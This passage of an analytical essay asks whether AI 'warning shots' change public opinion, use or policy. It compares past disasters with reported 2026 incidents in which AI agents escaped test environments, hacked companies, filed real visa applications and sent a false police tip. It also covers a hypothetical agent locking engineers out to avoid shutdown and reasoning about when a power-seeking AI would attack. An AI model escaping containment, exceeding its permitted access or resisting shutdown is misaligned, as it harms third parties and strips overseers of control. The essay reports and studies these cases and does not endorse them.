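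National law did not change after Sandy Hook either. In April 2013 a Senate bill to expand background checks on gun buyers received 54 of the 60 votes it needed, although large majorities supported it in opinion polls. Congress passed a more modest gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. Australia moved much faster after a man shot 35 people dead at Port Arthur in 1996. Within two weeks, its conservative prime minister had persuaded every state to ban most semi-automatic rifles.

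News coverage of shootings fades quickly, as Downs would expect. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who thinks reporters find it hard to build a story around consensus. Open conflict between the parties may therefore keep an issue in the news, but it also makes a law harder to pass.

Poliquin has since told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of gun control to respond to each new shooting better informed and "ready to promote specific policies". The same article reports that more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions. When one side prepares better, the other can respond by preparing too.

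### Agreements between countries

An international agreement is harder to reach than a national law because a majority vote can't bind a government that refuses to sign. One proposal in the AI governance debate lists five conditions that help a disaster lead to such an agreement: an institution able to draft a treaty already exists, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments have reasons to cooperate, and a workable solution is available.

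Chernobyl met all five conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and both Cold War blocs belonged to it. Workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident, and experts could trace the radiation to its source. The Soviet government was under pressure to show that it had become more open. After Three Mile Island, the IAEA had written voluntary guidelines on warning neighbours and sending help. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, governments had turned these guidelines into two binding treaties.

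The treaties imposed few obligations, which must have made them easier to accept. They require countries to report accidents that might affect others, and they set up a way to request help. They did not close any reactors or set safety standards for them, and a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994. People who hope for a "Chernobyl moment" in AI often hope for much more than Chernobyl produced at first.

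Fukushima received the same rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents, and governments could work through the same agency, but they agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Far less radioactive material reached other countries, so governments had less reason to accept binding rules. They also already had the treaties on warning and assistance.

The ozone case fits the conditions less well. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a dramatic seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which set limits on CFCs, followed in September 1987. Governments had adopted an earlier framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, two months before the scientists published, although AI Impacts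 credits the discovery for both treaties.

Three of the five conditions clearly held by 1987. The UN's environment programme had been running negotiations for years, ozone loss threatened people in many countries, and the American government and the largest CFC maker, DuPont, supported international limits. The other two held only partly. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and DuPont had said that substitutes for many uses were about five years away and would be worth producing only with regulation.

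Governments can therefore act without complete proof or a finished solution if acting is cheap enough for the most powerful participants. The Montreal Protocol also started with moderate cuts that members could tighten as evidence improved, which they did from 1990. With COVID-19, by contrast, governments disagreed about the virus's origin and about who should pay for or share vaccines, even though it had spread worldwide and the WHO already existed.

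### Which features recur?

Six of these cases can be compared on the features that people most often think matter.

| Case | Ready proposal | Clear culprit | Existing agency | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, United States | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Law in about 8 months |
| Thalidomide, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law within 3 months of the news |
| Chernobyl, treaties | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in 5 months |
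| Fukushima, Germany | Yes | None in Germany | Yes | Phase-out vote in under 4 months |
| COVID-19, treaty | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Treaty after about 5 years |
| Sandy Hook, US Congress | Yes | The gunman, but people disagreed about the role of guns | Yes | No major law for over 9 years |

An agency existed in every case, so having one can't explain why some responses were fast and others slow. An agency may still be necessary, and the FDA's role in 1937 and 1962 suggests that it helps, but testing this would require studying disasters in fields with no agency.

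In all four cases where the law changed quickly, a proposal was already prepared, which is good evidence that quick change depends on having one. Sandy Hook shows that a ready proposal isn't enough. A clear culprit seems less important, since Germany closed its reactors over an accident that no German company had caused. Perhaps agreement on which technology to blame matters more than agreement on which company to blame.

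Sandy Hook differs most clearly from the fast cases in that a determined minority in the Senate could block the bill and had strong reasons to do so. Drug companies had also fought Kefauver, but the thalidomide story made it very damaging for their allies to oppose him openly. In Germany, the party that had defended nuclear power changed sides. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on six cases, all chosen because they are well known. The gun study, which has far more data, also supports it, since the same kind of event had different effects depending on who controlled the legislature.

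## Did the 2026 break-ins by AI agents change opinion, use or policy?

The 2026 break-ins led the American government to demand reports of AI incidents and probably helped persuade OpenAI to hold back a model. They have had little visible effect on what the public thinks of AI or how much people use it. They are closer to what people mean by a warning shot than the chatbot lawsuits were, because AI agents did things that nobody had told them to do. But the break-ins are very recent, and some figures that seem to show the public's reaction may come from interviews that ended before most of the news was out.

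### The disclosures

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems earlier that week. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, and had intended to keep the test in a closed environment. The models escaped to the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never planned to release.

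Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI wanted to measure the most they could do, so it had given them a difficult hacking task, made them less likely to refuse, and left off safeguards that it uses in its products.

More cases followed. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website that publishes health spending statistics. The next day OpenAI said its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign of a break-in there.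 Also on 25 September, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes some stranger episodes that Anthropic disclosed in October. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to submit 20 incomplete applications. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

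The public often learned of these events long after they happened:

| What the AI did | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini hacked three companies | May | 18 September |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications | May and August | October |
| An OpenAI agent entered the Australian website | 18 June | 24 September |
| An Anthropic model sent the false police tip | July | October |
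| OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face | Mid-July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |

Hugging Face spotted the intruder itself and published the news within days. In the other cases the public learned of the break-in from an AI company, a newspaper or a government, usually months later. Google disclosed its case only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Australian case.

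These delays make the public's reaction harder to measure because the break-ins were disclosed at different times. A poll from August came after the first disclosure but before most of the others. The year's break-ins look much like the series of lesser failures that Paul Christiano expected.

The known damage was small. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, the Australian government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, and the State Department processed none of the visa applications. The break-ins are therefore a test of whether people respond to a sign of danger when hardly anybody has been hurt.

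### Misaligned models or careless testing?

The break-ins are mainly a warning about a few companies' security if careless testing caused them, but they are a warning about the technology if the cause was misalignment, meaning that the models pursued goals in ways their makers did not want.

There is good evidence of carelessness. Ortutay reports that industry critics blame many of the events on security lapses. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" had given its model access to the internet. The startup Irregular, which was running the tests in the Meta and Google cases, said that Meta's involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Several of the disclosures may therefore share a cause, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures.

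OpenAI's later technical report on Hugging Face concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore already had a tool that could have caught the problem, but was not using it in the test. Accounts also differ on who noticed first. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing sources who spoke to Reuters, says that OpenAI learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face's post. By 24 July, according to Fortune (2026), executives at other AI firms were demanding more details.

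In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) goes beyond blaming careless security and argues that the real lesson is how "self-serving hype" pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. Her suspicion has some basis, because a company that describes its own security failure as unprecedented is also advertising its models' capabilities to customers.

Still, carelessness can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had not given its models direct internet access, and they found their own way out. In the cases where somebody had left a connection open by mistake, that explains how a model could reach a stranger's computer, but not why it kept going once there were signs that the computer was real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined its three July cases and a fourth that it disclosed later. It judged the behaviour misaligned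 because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

Both causes were probably necessary. Either a secure test environment or a model that stopped when it reached a real company's systems would have prevented most of the break-ins. Sealing off the environment is the less durable fix. It protects outsiders during a test, but companies also sell agents that need the internet to do their jobs, and customers can't seal those off without making them useless. The visa applications are an early example. The model reached the real form without breaking into anything, and better security would not have stopped it from submitting an application.

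The news coverage leaned towards blaming the models. The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributes the claim that the model "went rogue" to OpenAI, but the company's announcement doesn't use the word "rogue" and describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test. Headlines that blame the technology might have made the public more wary of AI in general.

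### Opinion before and after

The best evidence on opinion comes from a question that Quinnipiac University asked in both spring and autumn. In its national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53 percent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent said it would do more good than harm. The university calls this "little changed" from its 30 March poll.

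Polls would have shown a large shift. If the break-ins had turned a fifth of the other Americans against AI, the 53 percent figure would have been about nine points higher than in March. Ordinary polling error could easily hide a shift of two or three points.

The March poll also hints at the trend before the break-ins, because Quinnipiac University reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives. Opinion was therefore getting worse before the break-ins and was roughly steady afterwards, which is the opposite of what a successful warning would produce. This trend rests on very few polls, too few to show either that the break-ins improved AI's reputation or that opinion would have stayed flat without them.

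The question is not ideal for measuring whether the break-ins changed opinion. An intrusion at a software company doesn't affect most people's daily lives, so someone could become much more worried about where AI is heading and still give the same answer. Quinnipiac's September poll asked a more relevant question, and 73 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But a single poll can't show whether the break-ins increased that concern.

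Respondents also had to choose which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so by themselves. After two months of news about agents acting on their own, 52 percent of Americans chose people and 33 percent chose agents. The question didn't measure how worried they were about each, and the share choosing agents may have been much smaller a year earlier.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it. Google's disclosure came out the same day, so few of these respondents can have heard about it. Quinnipiac published its results 12 days later, but it probably conducted some of its interviews before the Australian case and OpenAI's later disclosures.

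Quinnipiac found strong support for regulation. Eighty-six percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed this. On the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Nearly three quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

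Similar majorities existed before July, so the break-ins may not explain these. In February, most adults surveyed by Pew Research Center said that AI was advancing too quickly, and 58 percent told YouGov that they had little or no trust in it. Many Americans already expected AI to go wrong, so the break-ins probably didn't surprise them much. People who liked AI had the most room to change their minds, but they would have needed to see the break-ins as relevant to their own use of it.

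### Use after July

OpenAI's models caused the most famous of the break-ins, but by early November its main product, ChatGPT, was growing faster than it had all year. ChatGPT reportedly had 1.2 billion weekly users by then, 200 million more than 60 days before. That is growth of about 9.5 percent a month, compared with about 2 percent between February and July.

The same figures are consistent with a short pause in growth. ChatGPT had close to a billion users in late July and about 1 billion in early September. If those figures are exact, growth almost stopped in the six weeks after OpenAI's announcement and then recovered, much as passengers avoided the DC-10 for a few weeks in 1989. But "close to a billion" could mean 960 million or 995 million, a difference of a month or two of growth at the spring rate. Many students and office workers also take holidays in August. The figures are too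 rounded to distinguish a reaction to the announcement from a seasonal slowdown.

A much-quoted survey figure is even less informative about the break-ins than it looks. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August, based on polls by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. The March figure can be traced to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), which found that half of adults had used AI in the past week and 16 percent of those had used it nearly every day, or 8 percent of all adults.

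The second figure, 19 percent, cannot show that Americans heard about the break-ins and kept using AI anyway. It may come from the "August 2026 poll" that Ipsos (2026) ran with Epoch AI and published on 6 August. The interviews for that poll took place between 10 and 19 July, covered only people with jobs, and ended two days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. In that case, the figure describes use before the break-ins became widely known. If it comes from a separate survey in August, it covers only the first few weeks after the news and none of the September disclosures.

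Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) covers a better period, since it surveyed 2,015 adults between 9 and 11 October. But the pollsters changed the scale to make "5 or more days" the highest answer. People who use AI five days a week now fall into the top group, so that group would be larger even if nobody had changed their habits. The October poll is the first of a monthly series that will keep the same core questions, so researchers should have a consistent set of figures from before the next serious incident.

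YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* also shows growth. The share of Americans who used AI to write at least once a week rose from 12 percent in August 2025 to 17 percent a year later, while the share who never did fell from 60 percent to 51 percent. Nearly all of that year came before the first disclosure, so the increase shows little about the effect of the break-ins.

There is less evidence about businesses. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* includes an estimate from 5 October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month, even though these researchers knew more about the Hugging Face incident than almost anyone. Other firms may be more cautious, since OpenAI's researchers have unusual jobs and a stake in the technology.

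Investors did not seem frightened either. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By then, the company had disclosed several cases of its models acting without permission. The share price reflects a guess about future demand rather than the current number of customers, but investors would have had good reason to pay less if they had expected businesses to turn away from AI.

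These figures don't show what would have happened without the break-ins. After Volkswagen's scandal, researchers could compare German carmakers with foreign ones. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed break-ins within about two months, so the largest American AI companies don't include one without a scandal to use as a comparison. Without the break-ins, ChatGPT might have reached 1.25 billion users, or only 1.15 billion if the news coverage attracted users by showing how capable the models had become.

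The totals also can't show whether people gave agents less access, which would have been the most sensible reaction, since the break-ins involved agents that act by themselves. A worried user could keep asking ChatGPT for recipes but refuse to give an agent access to her email or bank account. A worried company could keep its chatbots but remove its agents' access to customer records. Neither change would reduce the number of weekly users. Researchers would need data on the permissions people give their agents, and none of these figures covers that.

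People had little personal reason to stop using their chatbots. The victims were organisations, and nobody reported an ordinary user's own chatbot breaking into their computer. Epoch AI's polls from June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. As with Grok's fake images, the people who benefited from the product were mostly not the people it harmed.

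### What governments did

Governments responded more than users did, mostly with executive action and voluntary guidance for companies. The table sorts the main responses by how binding they are.

| Type | Response | Planned before July? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | EU powers to inspect and fine AI developers | Yes | In force, with formal investigations reportedly close |
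| Enacted | New York's law on reporting AI safety incidents | Yes | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Ordered | White House demand that developers disclose incidents | No | Officials are designing the reporting process |
| Voluntary | US agencies' guidance on handling incidents | Partly | Published in October |
| Proposed | US bill to ban superintelligent AI | No | Not law |

The American government was already worried about AI and hacking. On 2 June, seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes it as an attempt to strengthen the country's defences after models such as Anthropic's Mythos exposed serious weaknesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order gave agencies until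 1 August to develop a voluntary system for companies to disclose information about their models.

Trump's first presidential order after the September disclosures, on 29 September, replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies shortly before the announcement, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

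The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump wanted the task force to lead an American push for dominance in AI, and that he gave no details of its powers or of any oversight. Although he said it would protect American lives, safety was not the stated reason for creating it, so it would be a stretch to call the task force a direct response to the break-ins.

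The task force's first demand was a more direct response. Within days of the task force's creation, Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip, and the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting in mid-October, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The 120 days run out in mid-February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the demand will become a rule with penalties.

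The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Hoefer explains that the guidance's central idea is to separate two kinds of event that news reports often confuse. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, whereas in a "control incident", the AI system causes the problem by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator had set. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

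The break-in at Hugging Face seems to be both. The visa applications look like only a control incident, since the State Department's systems were never compromised. When a criminal tricks an agent into attacking a company, the attack is not mainly a control incident, because the agent is following somebody's harmful instructions.

The guidance also covers near misses, events that could foreseeably have become control incidents but didn't. It recommends that companies keep logs that reveal any tampering, work out why each incident happened, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. A company that ignored these recommendations would break no new law. Hoefer points out that even a willing company has a reason to hold back, because a frank account of what went wrong could help someone who later sues or prosecutes it.

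The agencies had older work to draw on when they wrote the guidance, as officials did with the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. Trump's June order had already told all three to work on voluntary disclosure, and researchers had argued for years that AI companies should report near misses. But the definition of a control incident fits the summer's events so closely that the break-ins probably shaped it. Without them, the guidance might have concentrated on criminals who use AI to hack, which was the main worry in June.

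California and New York had legislated even earlier, so neither was reacting to the break-ins. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control as one only if somebody dies or is injured, so most of the 2026 break-ins probably fell outside it. New York's law, signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The break-ins may still affect how strictly officials apply these laws.

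Congress has considered much stronger measures. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in early December. The bill has not become law. It goes well beyond what most voters say they want, since more favour slowing AI than stopping it.

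The EU may be the first to use binding powers. Since 2 August its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU passed the act in 2024, so these powers were not a response to the break-ins. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

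Those investigations could fail because the act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers tests a company runs on its own models. The 2026 break-ins happened during such tests. If the lawyers are right, the EU may have little power over the testing stage, when these models escaped, despite its strong powers over the products that companies sell.

### What the companies did

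Of the known changes, OpenAI's involved the biggest sacrifices. In July it tightened the controls on its research systems and acknowledged that this would slow its research. It also shut down the prototype involved in the break-in, though it had never planned to sell that model. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess how the models had behaved. In its technical report, OpenAI says it plans to secure its research systems, monitor models' written reasoning, improve their alignment, and centralise its response to incidents.

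These measures did not end the disclosures. On 26 September, the day after it reported its agents' activity on US government websites, OpenAI said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. Two days later it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Ortutay, OpenAI said the model had become much better at completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model had been due out in October and also showed more deception.

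This is the strongest sign that the break-ins changed a company's behaviour. OpenAI gave up weeks of sales of a model that was otherwise ready, while its competitors kept selling theirs. OpenAI cited the model's test results, so it might have held the model back even without the break-ins. But releasing a model that tended to exceed its instructions would have been very hard in the week that a prime minister was complaining about one of the company's agents.

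The delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra could have come out. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November Epoch AI had published tests of both models. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. If that continues, the lasting effect would be a somewhat longer wait for each new model, a much smaller change than people who hope for warning shots usually have in mind.

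The companies also differed in how hard they looked for problems. Anthropic searched its old test records without waiting for a victim to complain, and it itself reported the visa applications to the government. It still took about two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who criticised the delay. A rule that companies must report incidents immediately is of limited use if the companies don't know the incidents have happened.

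### Other possible causes

Several other things happening in 2026 could explain the same changes. People were already worried about their jobs. In March, Quinnipiac found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and a February YouGov poll found that a majority did. Job losses affect far more people than a break-in at a software company, so they better explain the general pessimism in the polls, but they don't explain why regulators began to define incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions.

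The effect of concern about hacking is harder to separate from that of the break-ins. The White House had acted on that concern in June, and it might have asked companies for more information by the autumn even if every test had stayed inside its closed environment. However, the June order was about what people could do with powerful models, while the October guidance deals with what the models do without being told. This change is the best evidence that the break-ins influenced policy.

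Americans also voted for a new Congress on 3 November, and large majorities favoured safety standards, so candidates had reason to talk about AI even without the break-ins. The election may have helped the Sanders bill get attention. It is a weaker explanation for the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and weaker still for OpenAI's decision to pause its training.

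## What would a warning shot need in order to change policy?

A warning shot probably can't change policy unless AI clearly caused it, it comes early enough to matter, and a workable proposal already exists. Even then, governments could draw the wrong lesson from it. AI risk writers argued about this for years before the 2026 break-ins, which have not settled the argument.

### Would governments respond at all?

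Some writers expect the first AI attack on people to fail, and expect the failure to unite governments. An AI system trying to seize power has to guess when it will be strong enough. It can't wait forever, because its developers may replace it or a rival system may act first. If many systems make this guess, the most overconfident one attacks first. Suppose there are a thousand such systems, each needs 10 years to prepare, and their guesses follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2 years. The lowest guess will be about 3.5 years on average, so the first attack will come far too early and probably fail.

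The result depends on the guesses being independent. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may all make the same mistake, in which case the lowest of a thousand guesses would be little different from a single guess. With three independent systems, the lowest guess averages 8.3 years, which is much closer to ready. A weak attack might also reassure people that AI is easy to defeat.

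*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* makes the narrower claim that it would be enough to catch a capable model subverting security in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. More ambiguous behaviour probably would not be enough. The 2026 break-ins were ambiguous because the models were trying to do well on a test.

Nate Soares thinks governments would waste even a clear warning. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he treats COVID-19 as "a practice-run for AI". His test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought this should be far easier than restraining AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it. Only a handful of researchers wanted to do gain-of-function work, and public money often paid for it. Yet he judged that campaigners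 for a ban had achieved "approximately nothing".

Several readers objected in the comments. One listed threats that governments had taken seriously, sometimes before any disaster, such as the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and poorly guarded Soviet weapons. Another relayed someone else's argument that governments can be good at one task and bad at an easier one, so COVID-19 is "just one example". A third had found British policy surprisingly easy to influence during the pandemic. A defender of Soares answered that AI would require governments to do better than they ever have, and that the pandemic was the best chance to find out whether outsiders could help them do that.

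The result of Soares's test is now slightly better than he reported, because of the American funding restrictions of 2025. But a government that takes five years to act may still be too slow for AI. Another commenter suggested that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down even if policy stayed the same. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model in September 2026 fits that suggestion, though the delay was short.

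The most detailed argument that a warning shot could change policy comes from Chatham House, a British think tank. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that diplomacy on AI has stalled because the United States and China both put national advantage first. They think a crisis could make doing nothing less attractive and weaken the people who normally block agreements. In their view, the outcome would depend on how leaders describe the event, whether there is somebody whose authority to act is accepted, whether a legal or diplomatic route already exists, and whether the main players gain from lasting reform.

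Wilkinson and colleagues concede that "crises have not reliably produced good governance". Like Soares, they don't expect much from a crisis that nobody has prepared for, but they and Soares disagree about whether preparation would work. The paper's three main cases, the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, are too few to settle that disagreement.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an event works as a warning only if people quickly recognise it as evidence of a danger they already understood, and know what to do next. She imagines an AI system killing thousands of intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating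 end-of-life care instead. She therefore wants campaigners to persuade the public now, as they would if no disaster were coming.

Thalidomide is a partial counterexample. Few Americans probably knew much about drug testing in 1962, but some senators and regulators were prepared, and that was enough. Preparation can also divide people. After American mass shootings, both sides of the gun debate already had an explanation and drew opposite conclusions. Elmore's argument is more convincing for events whose cause is confusing, as it would be for many AI failures.

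Others think governments may not need a disaster before they act, because AI threatens politicians themselves. Politicians are unlikely to die in most disasters, so they can wait until voters demand action. An AI system that escaped human control could kill everyone, including politicians. On this view, AI is more like nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one.

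But governments that understood the bomb responded by building it. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, failed to agree on how, and built thousands. Personal danger to leaders was not enough either. COVID-19 put a British prime minister in intensive care and an American president in hospital, but neither country prepared thoroughly for the next pandemic. Leaders would have to believe both that AI could kill them and that building it first would not protect them, because a leader who believed only the first would have a reason to race to build it.

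### Eight criteria and an invented blackout

A framework from the discussion site LessWrong lists eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. An invented event illustrates them. A power company lets an AI agent run its network to cut costs. During a January cold spell, the agent starts making strange decisions. When engineers try to switch it off, it locks them out so that it can finish its task. Two million people lose power for three days, and 60 die.

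| Criterion | What it requires | How the blackout does |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a real chance of happening | Uncertain, as few companies would give an agent this much control |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent something worse | Uncertain, as nobody knows how much time is left |
| Visceral | People feel its force | Pass |
| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short period | Pass |
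| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Partial pass, as blackouts are familiar but the lockout is not |
| Attribution | People believe AI caused it | Uncertain, as early reports would probably blame the weather |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful, as they may blame the power company |
| Response available | A credible proposal has supporters in a position to advance it | Pass for rules on power networks, doubtful for limits on AI in general |

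The blackout would probably change how power companies use AI, but it might do little to slow the development of more capable systems, which is the effect the framework is for judging. Someone who wanted only safer power networks could ignore the backlash criterion and consider the blackout a successful warning shot.

Some of the criteria conflict. If an event is likely enough to count on, many people will have predicted it, so it will surprise them less. An early event leaves more time to respond, but early systems are weaker and tend to do less harm. If the harm is great enough to shock everyone, the systems may already be close to uncontrollable.

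Preparation and surprise also conflict, because people can't draft a law in advance for an event they didn't foresee. The event most likely to change policy may be one that surprises the public but not specialists, as the sulfanilamide deaths did in 1937.

A severe incident can be hard to attribute to AI. An engineered pandemic would be terrifying, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped somebody make a virus would be harder still. Governments would also be busy with the pandemic, and they might want more AI to help find a vaccine. The framework paper also examines military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

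### How a warning shot could make things worse

A government that blames the wrong culprit may choose a response that helps the real one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run by the research organisation RAND, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew at first who was responsible. If it was China, the players wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks, which would be hard to do while preparing to fight it. The players learned in the second half that AI agents were responsible, but a real government might have mobilised against China by then.

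Blaming the technology can be a mistake too. The day after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress announced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems. Klonick argues that a kill switch suits a machine that is too powerful, whereas this incident involved a company that had turned off its own safeguards. She would prefer liability for harm to third parties and outside audits of testing. She also wants mandatory incident reports, which the bill included, so her proposals overlap with the bill more than her criticism suggests.

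Her warning that bad rules are hard to remove is more persuasive. Almost everyone dislikes website cookie notices, but they survive because replacing a rule takes new political effort. A law written for the last accident could likewise delay a better law for years. If Congress responded to the hypothetical blackout by banning AI agents from power networks, the next accident might happen in a hospital or a bank, which the ban wouldn't cover.

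Strict rules in one country may also slow the most careful developers without slowing the reckless ones. One AI risk writer guessed that an early warning shot had an 85 percent chance of making no major difference, a 12 percent chance of making things much worse, and a 3 percent chance of making them much better. The writer called these numbers very unreliable, and they rest on judgement rather than data.

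Fear can also make governments speed up. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Americans worried that the same rockets could carry nuclear warheads. Within a year Congress had passed a large education bill to train more scientists, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik succeeded as a warning in that it changed policy quickly, but Americans thought the danger was falling behind, so the new policy was to go faster. An AI disaster in China might likewise lead the US government to speed up AI development.

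The break-in at Hugging Face produced a mild version of this. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, more than 40 companies and other organisations, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, formed an alliance to develop open AI tools for cyberdefence. The alliance is a sensible response to hacking, but its work involves building more AI.

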